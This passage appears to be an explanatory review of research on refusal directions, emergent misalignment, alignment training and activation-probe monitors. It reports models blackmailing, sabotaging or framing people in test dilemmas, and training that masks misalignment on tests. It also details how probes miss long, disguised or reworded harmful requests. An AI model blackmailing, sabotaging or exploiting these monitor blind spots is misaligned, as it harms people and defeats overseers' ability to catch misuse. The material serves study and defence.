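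Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Suppose some activations have a projection of 1 onto r and 2 onto v, which is perpendicular to r. The next layer adds half of the v projection to the r projection, making it 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Adding 2v before that layer raises the v projection to 4 and leaves the r projection at 1, but after the layer the r projection is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. Changing the activations along either of two perpendicular refusal directions also changed them along the other in later layers.

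The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer considered. The researchers found several directions that nearly meet this condition and influence refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of them together affected refusal more than intervening on one alone, which is good evidence for more than one mechanism.

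The search doesn't show how often the model uses each mechanism, because it selects directions that control refusal, whether or not the model uses them much on ordinary prompts. The researchers did show that changing the prompt alone can alter the activity along one of these directions, so a user's text can affect at least that one.

Their search also found a direction with a better trade-off than the usual difference of averages. On a benchmark of harmful prompts and similar-sounding harmless ones, it led models to refuse more harmful requests at any level of over-refusal. So the uniform trade-off Joad and colleagues found holds for their 11 directions but not for every direction. A real model isn't a simple sum, and a different direction can sometimes change which requests it refuses first.

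### How many directions does steering need?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. Control should improve up to that number and level off beyond it. For refusal of harmful requests, the number was one in both small models tested, and different extraction methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well. A behaviour can therefore have both a steering dimensionality of one and a five-dimensional cone, because many different directions can each be enough to control it.

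They got a very different result for refusals unrelated to safety, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request and a user asks how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, attempts to induce refusal stopped improving after three dimensions, and attempts to suppress it had little effect with any number of dimensions.

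Part of the contrast may come from the method. The researchers built the safety directions from prompts the model had not yet answered, and the general ones from prompts followed by complete replies. The general directions may therefore reflect what a finished refusal looks like more than what causes one.

### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training creates refusals. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map from its activations before training to those afterwards:

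activations after ≈ W × (activations before) + b

The largest components of W − I, where I is the map that leaves activations unchanged, are the directions that training altered most. A single component explained nearly all of the change in the early layers, but explaining the change in the middle layers took more components. The largest (“dominant”) component predicted refusal accurately in later layers.

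The smaller components responded to the form of a request more than to its harmfulness. One responded to fictional or hypothetical framing and tended to lower the dominant component in later layers, making refusal less likely. Another responded to signs of role-play and tended to raise the dominant component. Without a third, the model lost its learned ability to refuse one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others.

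An overseer who watched only the dominant component could predict most refusals. But the same reading could come from a harmful subject or a familiar jailbreak format, and a new format might not produce it. The analysis also shows only what this training changed, so if the model could already recognise harmful subjects, that ability might not appear among the components.

### Refusal in models that reason first

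Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a refusal can persist in that text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek away from refusal. When they kept its original reasoning in place, steering changed fewer than half of its decisions. This reasoning seemed to restore the refusal that steering had weakened. Reasoning that the model wrote under steering also preserved some of the effect after the steering stopped.

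This matters for closure because the written reasoning carries information from earlier activations that later tokens can use. A forecast of refusal would therefore need to include the text as well as the current projection onto a refusal direction. It also complicates steering, because if an intervention changes the activations but not the written reasoning, that reasoning may partly undo the intervention's effect.

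The experiment used only one model and didn't test which parts of the reasoning affect the decision. It also tested only pushes away from refusal. An overseer who pushed a reasoning model towards refusal might meet the same resistance if the model had already concluded in its reasoning that it should help.

### Finding out why a model refused

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "refusal is one direction". Causal linearity means that changing one direction changes the behaviour. Representational linearity means that one direction summarises how the activations vary when the behaviour occurs. An overseer needs causal linearity to produce refusals but can't rely on it to explain them, because the toy model's sum controls every refusal but doesn't show whether a, b or c was high.

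In Llama 3.1 8B, both claims nearly held for refusals of harmful requests, but neither held for mistaken refusals, such as declining the harmless task of labelling the sentiment of a violent sentence. The activations behind mistaken refusals stayed close to those for the same task without a refusal, and the direction between the two varied by task. On average, this direction had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. The evidence is thin because it comes from 48 mistaken refusals in just two tasks.

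A more useful diagnosis would measure the suspected causes separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one direction for whether a model treats a request as harmful and another for whether it refuses. Steering along the first can make the model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the second tends to make it refuse without changing that judgement. A post about the same work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that a model may refuse an instruction it internally judges harmless. An overseer who read both directions could flag such refusals as possible mistakes, though some would be proper responses to missing information or impossible tasks.

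A model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the actual cause. Researchers steered Gemma towards confusion, which made it reply that it didn't understand a question about stealing money, even though the question was clear.

Labels for individual features can also mislead. Joad and colleagues used an AI model to label features from the prompts that activated them most. The model labeled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when the prompts were about crime, but gave the same feature a label about transcribing or translating attached media when the prompts were unsupported requests. Either the feature responds to something both kinds of prompt share, or the labels reflect the sample of prompts more than the feature. In both cases, an overseer who saw the feature activate could not tell from that which kind of request had caused the refusal.

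### Refusing more only where it is warranted

To spare harmless requests, a push towards refusal has to depend on the activations, as activation capping does:

new h = h + s(h) × v

Here v is a refusal direction, and s(h) is a strength computed from the activations h. This strength should be near zero for harmless requests. A single direction v may be enough, but the overseer also needs a readout that makes s(h) large when the model should refuse.

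Several methods adjust refusal steering to the input. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes CAST, which turns steering on when the activations match a chosen pattern, and AdaSteer, which sets its strength using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead learns to compute the steering vector from the activations, constrained so that the vector is close to zero for typical harmless requests. For example, if harmless requests varied only along the first two of three dimensions, a steering vector computed only from the third would leave them unchanged. In two models, AlphaSteer barely moved the activations for harmless prompts but shifted those for jailbreaks towards refusal.

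The readout is the weak point. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) argues that most conditional methods are inaccurate because they rely on fixed rules or on-off triggers. Its method varies the steering strength continuously, and it reduced toxic text with less loss of performance than CAST or AlphaSteer. This test was on toxicity, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal.

Reducing mistaken refusals requires the same selectivity. In experiments by Maskey and colleagues, a single correction for all tasks removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones. A correction tailored to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals in the test, but the share of harmful requests that the model refused still fell from 65% to 30%. A developer who checked only for over-refusal would have missed that drop.

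Developers can also fine-tune a model so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes doing this by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. This addresses requests that a model recognises as harmful but answers anyway, though it does not help when the model fails to recognise the harm.

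## Do a few quantities describe how misbehaviour arises in training?

If a few quantities tracked emerging misbehaviour, a developer could stop a training run or change its data before releasing the model. Theorists have reduced the course of learning in some simple networks to three numbers. In language models, a single direction accounts for much of the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training causes. There is little evidence that this direction gives early warning, and some kinds of alignment training change the results of one test of misbehaviour but not others.

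### Learning in three numbers

Training adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. A network with millions of parameters moves through a space with millions of dimensions, but equations with far fewer variables can describe some features of that movement.

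van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, studied a network learning to give two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two different outputs. They followed three numbers. H is the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs, D is the squared distance between its two outputs, and w compares the difference between those outputs with the difference there should be:

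w = D − (output difference) · (target difference)

dH/dt = −(1/τ) × |x₂ − x₁|² × w

The constant τ sets the speed. If the outputs differ by half as much as they should, in the right direction, w is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 times the squared target difference. H then grows, so the two representations move apart. When the outputs are right, w is zero and the representations stop moving. The equations for D and w also contain only these three numbers and some constants, so the closure is exact.

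With two fitted constants, van Rossem and Saxe's theory matched a 20-layer network with roughly five million parameters, and variants with other architectures. The theory assumes the two representations start close together, and it fails when the initial weights are very large. It was still qualitatively right for a zero and a one in a network learning to read handwritten digits, where thousands of other examples also affect the pair.

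Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, found a similar reduction for a network of N neurons that feed back into one another. The network has N² recurrent weights between neurons, N input weights and N output weights, or 10,200 weights in total if N is 100. When the weights start small, they first line up along one direction. Three numbers then describe the rest of learning: the strengths of the input, output and recurrent weights.

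However, the reduction to three strengths applies only late in training. Which direction dominates is decided earlier and depends on the starting weights and on which directions have the least noise. The three strengths contain no information about this, so a developer who tracked only them would miss the stage that determines what the network will represent.

### Gradual causes of a sudden change

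Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) produced it in a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

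The researchers then worked out the network's algorithm, which turns numbers into rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° past a full circle, or 2 o'clock. The network does this at five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so its answers depend on ten directions in its activations. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and removing them made the predictions worse than uniform guessing.

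Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures, which track a change before it shows in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove those frequencies.

| Phase | Epochs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, and the network does not yet use the five frequencies |
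| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops as the memorised solution disappears |

The measures changed thousands of epochs before the behaviour did, but the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, so they could not have used the measures as an early warning during that training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of models, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures are specific to this task and cannot predict when the jump will come. A developer could use such a measure when retraining a model that has already failed, provided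 the new model fails by the same mechanism.

A much cruder variable, the size of the parameters, gives some control without any knowledge of the algorithm. The cleanup depends on weight decay, which shrinks the parameters throughout training and so favours the solution that needs smaller parameters. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok. The review also reports that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by changing the parameters' overall size at the start of training.

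### A measure that needs no mechanism

The local learning coefficient measures how freely the parameters can vary around their current values without raising the loss much. It can reveal a change that nobody specified in advance.

Take a model with one parameter, w, and ask which values keep the loss below a small number ε. If the loss is w², they form an interval of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients. With many parameters, the volume of the low-loss region near a minimum behaves like:

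V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the coefficient, and c and m are constants. An ordinary parameter adds 1/2 to λ and a parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing, so λ measures the model's effective complexity.

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, which explains how gradual learning can produce abrupt change. After n examples, a learner that follows Bayes' rule favours roughly the solution with the smallest value of n × loss + λ × log n, where λ is the coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. The simple solution has the smaller value until about 9,100 examples, when the learner switches to the complex one. Neural networks do not train by Bayes' rule, so for them this is an analogy.

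In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the analogy on a language model with three million parameters. They estimated λ at many checkpoints by making small changes to the parameters and measuring how much the loss rose, then used plateaus in the curve of these estimates to divide training into five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, it built a circuit that copies patterns from earlier in a text, so that after one "Ada Lovelace" it expects "Lovelace" whenever "Ada" reappears. They found no change in the model that matched the fifth stage.

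Their other model, with 50,000 parameters, is more relevant to safety. It learned to fit a line to examples in its input. In its third and fourth stages of training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer watching the ordinary loss would have seen only improvement, while λ fell markedly.

λ also fell while the language model was building its useful copying circuit, so a fall does not by itself indicate trouble. Developers can use the coefficient to decide when to inspect a model, but it does not show them what to look for. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to appear in λ, so a tendency to misbehave in rare situations might be too small to register. They also have not established that changes in λ cause changes in the model.

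### A shared path through training

Very different networks can also follow nearly the same path during training. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, training method and starting weights. They saved each one about 70 times along the way, giving 151,407 models to compare.

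They compared the models' predictions, not their parameters. Each model gives ten probabilities for each of 50,000 images. The ten sum to one, so only nine are free, and a model's predictions are a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances between models, and 50 captured 98%. With a larger set of images in 1,000 categories, the same numbers of dimensions captured 84% and 96%. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones, but faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon rejoined that path.

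*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the low dimension to the task, not to a lack of flexibility in the networks. That makes sense, because all the networks start from uninformed predictions and are trained towards the same correct labels.

It also limits what an overseer can learn from the path. If someone trains a network to misclassify ten particular images out of the 50,000, its predictions still match a normal network's on 99.98% of the images, so it lies almost exactly on the shared path. Those ten errors may be all the overseer cares about, and choosing variables by how much they vary can again miss them.

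### Where the gradient points and where learning happens

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, inferred that learning may happen mostly within a small subspace of the parameter space. At any point in training, the loss curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. In image classifiers, the number of steep directions was about the number of categories, so about ten for a ten-category task. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient lay within these directions, and the subspace they span then changed only slowly.

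Most of each training step lies in the steep directions, but the small remainder lowers the loss, so an overseer who watched only the steep directions would miss the part that matters for learning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers trained a network normally and then restricted its steps. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each step in the steep directions, but fell just as in normal training when they removed that part and kept the remainder.

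This can happen in a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Let the loss be ½(100x² + y²), with x running across the valley and y along it. At x = 0.05 and y = 1, the gradient is (5, 1), so the steep direction accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of its squared length. But x contributes only 0.125 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5, so moving only across the valley can remove at most a fifth of the loss.

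Normal training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the errors in these estimates keep pushing the parameters back up the sides of the valley, so they never settle on its floor. When researchers used the whole dataset for every step and kept the steps small, the gradient no longer pointed in the steep directions.

The steep directions still matter for stability, since training without them from the start often diverged at larger step sizes. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that they mainly explain how steep the valley becomes, not how the loss falls. *BSFA* (2025) reports that resizing steps in the steep directions hardly changes the speed of learning, while resizing them in the other directions changes it markedly. The exact result depends on step size, and *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the conditions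 under which a step restricted to the steep directions, or to the others, lowers the loss.

Learning may still need far fewer dimensions than a network has parameters. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) confined a network's training to a subspace of about 750 dimensions, and to another of about 1,000, with little harm to its final performance. Those are far more dimensions than anyone could watch by eye. The researchers found the subspaces by analysing how a completed run depended on its starting point.

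### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Between 2% and 50% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the prompts. Broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. The researchers were surprised by it, and experts in a separate, pre-registered survey failed to predict it.

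The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. Sparse autoencoders, used to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, showed changes in several features that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and its activity predicted whether a model would misbehave, which is evidence for both steering and readout. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment, which suggests that the harmful training had mostly shifted the model towards a character it could already represent.

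The change to the parameters can be tiny too. Edward Turner and colleagues used rank-one fine-tuning, which leaves a layer's original parameters alone and adds one term to its output:

new output = old output + (a · h) × b

Training sets the vectors a and b. The layer's output changes only along b, by an amount that depends on the projection of the layer's input h onto a. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that, across model families and sizes, such fine-tuning learns the misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps.

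Fine-tuning on different harmful datasets also changes a model's parameters in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that these changes lie in shared subspaces, and that blending the parameters of two models, each fine-tuned on a different harmful task, gives a model that is still harmful. The blending result is weaker evidence, because models fine-tuned from the same starting point often blend well whatever they have learned. The similarity of the parameter changes could come from the question-and-answer format that all these datasets share, so it is stronger evidence if harmless fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

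### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model trained to give bad medical advice can become malicious on other subjects too, although the training task doesn't obviously require it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers found a direction for general misalignment that different fine-tuned models share. They also trained a narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the subject of its training data, by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust to perturbation and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

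A toy model shows how efficiency alone could favour it. Suppose training has to raise a model's score for harmful medical answers by 2. It can strengthen a general tendency to harm, a, or a tendency specific to medicine, b, and pretraining has left the general one with twice the effect:

score = 2a + b

Starting from zero, gradient descent raises a twice as fast as b and stops at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. The general tendency, a, therefore supplies 1.6 of the 2 points, although b alone could have fitted the data perfectly. The data contain only medical questions, so training does not penalise the effect of a on other answers. Adding a penalty for changing those answers discourages raising a and shifts the learning to b.

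A good explanation of why one direction keeps turning up is that the fine-tuned models inherit it from pretraining. But an overseer who monitors this general direction could miss a model that has learned a narrow solution. Narrow solutions are harder to learn by accident, but an attacker could use the penalty to produce one deliberately.

### Do internal variables give early warning?

The most direct evidence comes from a small exploratory experiment on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. The experimenter fine-tuned them on medical advice, replacing 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the good advice with bad, and compared each model's activations at layer 12 with those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, the activations moved 28% as far from the clean model's as they did with 100%, and with 10% they moved 45% as far.

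Behaviour lagged well behind, with AI judges flagging a meaningful share of answers to open-ended questions only when all the advice was bad. An automated search for more revealing prompts lowered that threshold to 50% bad advice.

The gap may overstate how much warning the activations give. Two models trained on different samples of good advice would also differ somewhat, so the 28% needs to be compared with that ordinary variation. The distance rises for harmless changes as well as harmful ones, because it doesn't measure the direction of the change. Projecting the change onto a known misalignment direction would fix this. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and a developer who doesn't know that the data are poisoned has no clean version to train one on. Even with the projection, the 5% model might be dangerous in ways the questions missed, or it might not be dangerous at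 all.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop study, tracked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fine-tuning in six runs. An AI judge scored the model for hallucination and "evil" every two steps. On bad medical data, hallucination rose from step 2 and "evil" from steps 14 to 16, about 3–4% of the way through training. The researchers suggest using hallucination as an early warning sign.

The researchers put hallucination's lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, but the reported steps place the two onsets only six or seven checkpoints apart. The larger figure can't be the gap between onsets, because step 16 is only the eighth checkpoint. Hallucination also gives false alarms. On bad maths data, it passed 60 on a 100-point scale while evil stayed below 1. Both traits are scores for behaviour, so the study doesn't test whether activations would have given earlier warning. The researchers also did not try stopping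 a run when hallucination rose.

Critical slowing down, an effect known from physics, could be a more general warning sign. Close to some transitions, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. If a disturbance x changes at a rate of −rx, it shrinks to 37% of its original size in a time of 1/r, so the recovery time grows without limit as r approaches zero. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derives a quantity that detects this slowing during training. The quantity works for second-order transitions, in which the order parameter changes continuously. A first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps, need not give this warning, and nobody has yet shown which kind emergent misalignment is.

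### More than one quantity

If one quantity described emergent misalignment, a model's value on it should predict its behaviour across many kinds of prompt. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (ICML 2026) found that the effect of harmful training varies across prompts. Misalignment appeared more readily when the test prompts had a similar functional structure to the training prompts, when they left more room for a coherent harmful answer, and when the model had learned the target behaviour more reliably. The mix of pretraining data also mattered.

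A shared direction is still possible. The data could determine how far training moves a model along it, and the prompt could determine how much that movement affects the answer. An overseer would then need to know the prompt as well as the model's projection onto that direction. The same study examines subliminal learning, in which a model becomes misaligned by training on seemingly harmless data from a harmful model. Screening the training examples for harmful content would not catch this.

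In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose a different account, in which harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing various characters. They compared each original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code.

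Training on insecure code raised the variation between characters by 55% on average and cut each character's consistency by 65%. Training on secure code left the variation almost unchanged and reduced consistency less, so training on code in general does not explain the result. When the models trained on insecure code answered without playing a character, their scores clustered near the top of the scale. The original models did not score this way even when they played toxic characters, which counts somewhat against the idea that emergent misalignment simply switches on a toxic character.

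The evidence is purely behavioural, so it does not show what changed inside the models. Both accounts could be partly true, with a toxic character becoming more active and all characters becoming less stable. In that case, an overseer would need to measure both the average projection onto the toxic direction and how much it varies, because the average alone would not reveal the instability.

### Which alignment training carries over?

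If misalignment were a single quantity, training a model to misbehave less on one evaluation would make it misbehave less on all of them.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different data:

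| Training data | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| The same, expanded to about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data gave the best results in those audits, even though its conversations only show the model talking to a user and never having to act. So training was changing at least two things, the model's behaviour in one type of dilemma and its behaviour more generally, and the first can improve without the second.

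Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases similar to the test makes its misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

The explanations a model gives in its training data seem to matter more than the choices it makes. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), the misbehaviour rate on the tests was 19% instead of 1%.

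The effects of narrow harmful training spread widely, but those of narrow good training often do not. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. The efficiency argument may explain why. A model that already behaves well in most conversations can fit a set of good decisions in dilemmas by learning a small exception, but advice that includes its reasons is hard to imitate without drawing on something more general. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

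Training on documents also improved behaviour on tests that the documents weren't written to resemble. After the researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The model's character seems to be part of the explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

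What a model learns from alignment training also depends on what it learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of their values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A developer who tracked only the alignment data, or only the loss on it, could not have predicted which values each model would adopt.

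Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and tested a limited set of failures. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

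## What do monitors that read a few variables catch and miss?

Alignment training doesn't remove every failure, so developers also monitor models in use. The monitors that need the least compute are probes, which calculate one number from a model's activations. They need so little that developers can run them on every conversation, and they can recognise familiar kinds of harm about as well as a mid-sized language model. They miss far more when harm comes in an unfamiliar format. Because harmful conversations are rare, most of a probe's alarms are false, so developers need a more capable second check on the conversations it flags.

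### Building a probe

Suppose a developer wants to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer collects example prompts and labels each one harmful or harmless, then runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

The score is the projection of the activations h onto the direction of the weights w, rescaled and shifted. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. With toy activations h = (3, 1, −2), weights w = (1, 0.5, 0) and a shift of b = −2, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

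Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The toy prompt's loss is 0.20 if it is harmful and 1.70 if it is harmless. In the harmless case, training will change the weights to lower the prompt's score.

A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the probe has to combine them into one score. It can average the tokens' scores or take the highest. An attention probe learns a second set of weights that set how much each token counts towards the average.

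Finally, the developer chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold detects more harm but causes more false alarms. The model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. The probes read activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. Its first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations and then write messages about them in varied tones, styles and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could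 label too easily.

They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. On average, the best probes ranked a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. These probes performed comparably to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the compute.

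The result looks weaker at a threshold a company might use. When 1% of low-stakes conversations triggered false alarms, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The ranking score is much higher because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce an intolerable number of false alarms.

Hand-written examples show that the probe relied partly on wording. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Prompts advocating "responsible money laundering" could get past it. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

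Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the test datasets' sources to the probes' training data noticeably improved their performance. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B used as a monitor. A developer can therefore improve a probe already in use with little extra data, but someone must first find and label examples of the harm in that setting. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels of what counts as high stakes, though these largely matched human labels on a sample.

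### One request in a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to separate from legitimate security work. The prompts can also be very long, and some test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Training one type of probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so the researchers looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

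For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. They also tested disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a harmful request as part of a story and an automated check confirmed that the answer was still harmful. The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor:

| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
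|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging scores across tokens fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The request averages 5 on its own, but in a prompt of a million tokens the average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for harmless text.

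Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance of raising a false alarm. In the tests, one probe that summed the highest scores from several sets of weights raised false alarms on 82% of ordinary long prompts.

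The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window, then takes the highest. This makes a single unusual token less likely to trigger it, while a short harmful passage can still stand out. Probe design mattered much more than random variation between training runs. Going from the simplest probe to the best design cut the overall error by about four percentage points, while choosing the best of 100 training runs of the same design typically cut it by 0.3 points.

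A low overall error can hide a kind of attack that the monitor almost always misses. The researchers' measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, which is reasonable when attacks are rare. By that measure, the simplest probe had an error of 6.2%, even though it missed nearly every long attack. An attacker who learned this could put every request in a long prompt, so an overseer needs to see the error rate for each format.

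Disguise was a bigger problem than length for the selected probe, which missed more than twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, against 14% for Flash, but it raised fewer false alarms on legitimate security questions. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Google has still used their findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini, where even an imperfect probe makes casual misuse harder.

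### Lies or a template?

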